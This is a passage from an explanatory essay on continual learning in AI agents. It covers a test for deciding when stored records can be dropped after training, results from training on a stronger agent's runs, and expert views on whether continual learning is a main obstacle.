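A developer then has to decide when the notes can go. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, describe a system that tests this before removing anything. It stores records of an agent's work by skill, along with demonstrations from a stronger model. After training an adapter on them, it sets the trained model without the records against the original model with the records, on examples it has held back. The records leave retrieval only if

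score_trained − score_original ≥ δ and score_trained > α.

The margin δ can be slightly negative to tolerate a small loss, and α sets a minimum standard. Without α, the system could discard useful records because both models were equally bad.

The researchers tried this on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. Qwen3-8B had 600 records covering five skills, and three skills passed. On a fourth, the trained model did worse than the original model with its records. On a fifth, it did better but still fell short of the 50% minimum. The effect of different rules on new questions was:

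| Rule | Records still available | Score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all records | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove records after training | 13 | 66.8 |
| Remove records at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove records that pass the test | 269 | 70.9 |

Training on a record does not always make the record unnecessary, but a fairly simple test can identify many that are not needed. Records removed from retrieval remain in an archive. Yang and colleagues also point out that removing a record from retrieval would not erase what the weights have absorbed from it, which matters if the record contains a customer's private data.

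In ENGRAM, a model trained on a set of records, without retrieval, beat a frozen model that retrieved from the same records on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.9 points. The full system, which uses both training and retrieval, beat the frozen model by 3.1 to 8.4 points. Weight updates did better here than in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, probably because ENGRAM learns by imitating a stronger model's successful actions, while their agents had to find out what worked from their own attempts.

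On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system used 43% fewer input tokens per task than the frozen model with records, but took 66 seconds instead of 44.

One agent's recorded work can also train a different model. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a stronger agent carried out chains of dependent steps in a simulated email app, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Qwen-8B had failed at every chain of more than one step. After training on the stronger agent's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 7% of ten-step chains. A playbook raised the larger Qwen-32B's completion rate on three-step chains from 32% to 47% without changing its weights.

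Training on agents' work could carry experience from one deployment to every user of a later model. This is ordinary training, so it happens between model versions and not while an agent is working. The email result also covers only one app, so it is little evidence of whether the smaller model became better at office work in general.

### Is continual learning a main obstacle?

*Continual learning* means adding new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones. Researchers disagree about how much its absence holds AI back. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this absence a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within the next few years, Transformer reports. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. On this view, employees become valuable by learning the job, so a model that starts each day with the same weights can't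 fully replace them, however good its notes are.

That August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others thought a solution might not be necessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world even without a solution.

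Some of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts agents that revise their prompts and rule files while their weights stay fixed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a system must learn throughout one uninterrupted life, without being told where one task ends and the next begins, and without having the consequences of its mistakes undone. The agents of Mirtaheri and colleagues would not meet this standard, because each attempt began in a fresh copy of the environment, which erased any wrong payment request.

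The 2026 results support Amodei's position under the broader definition. Stored experience clearly helped Claude Opus 5.5 with an unfamiliar database, and most of Qwen3.5-9B's improvement came from context. If an employer mainly needs an agent to learn one firm's systems, current methods already meet a good part of that need.

Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic so far. The experiments that updated an agent's weights used models with no more than 9 billion parameters and mostly tested them on the kind of work they had just practised. Different methods worked best on different tasks, and the best one for keeping old skills was among the worst at replacing outdated facts. Companies may have better results that they haven't published. Patel's forecast covers several years, so one year of small experiments can't refute it. The experiments also don't test whether an agent could grow into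 a job over months as a person does.
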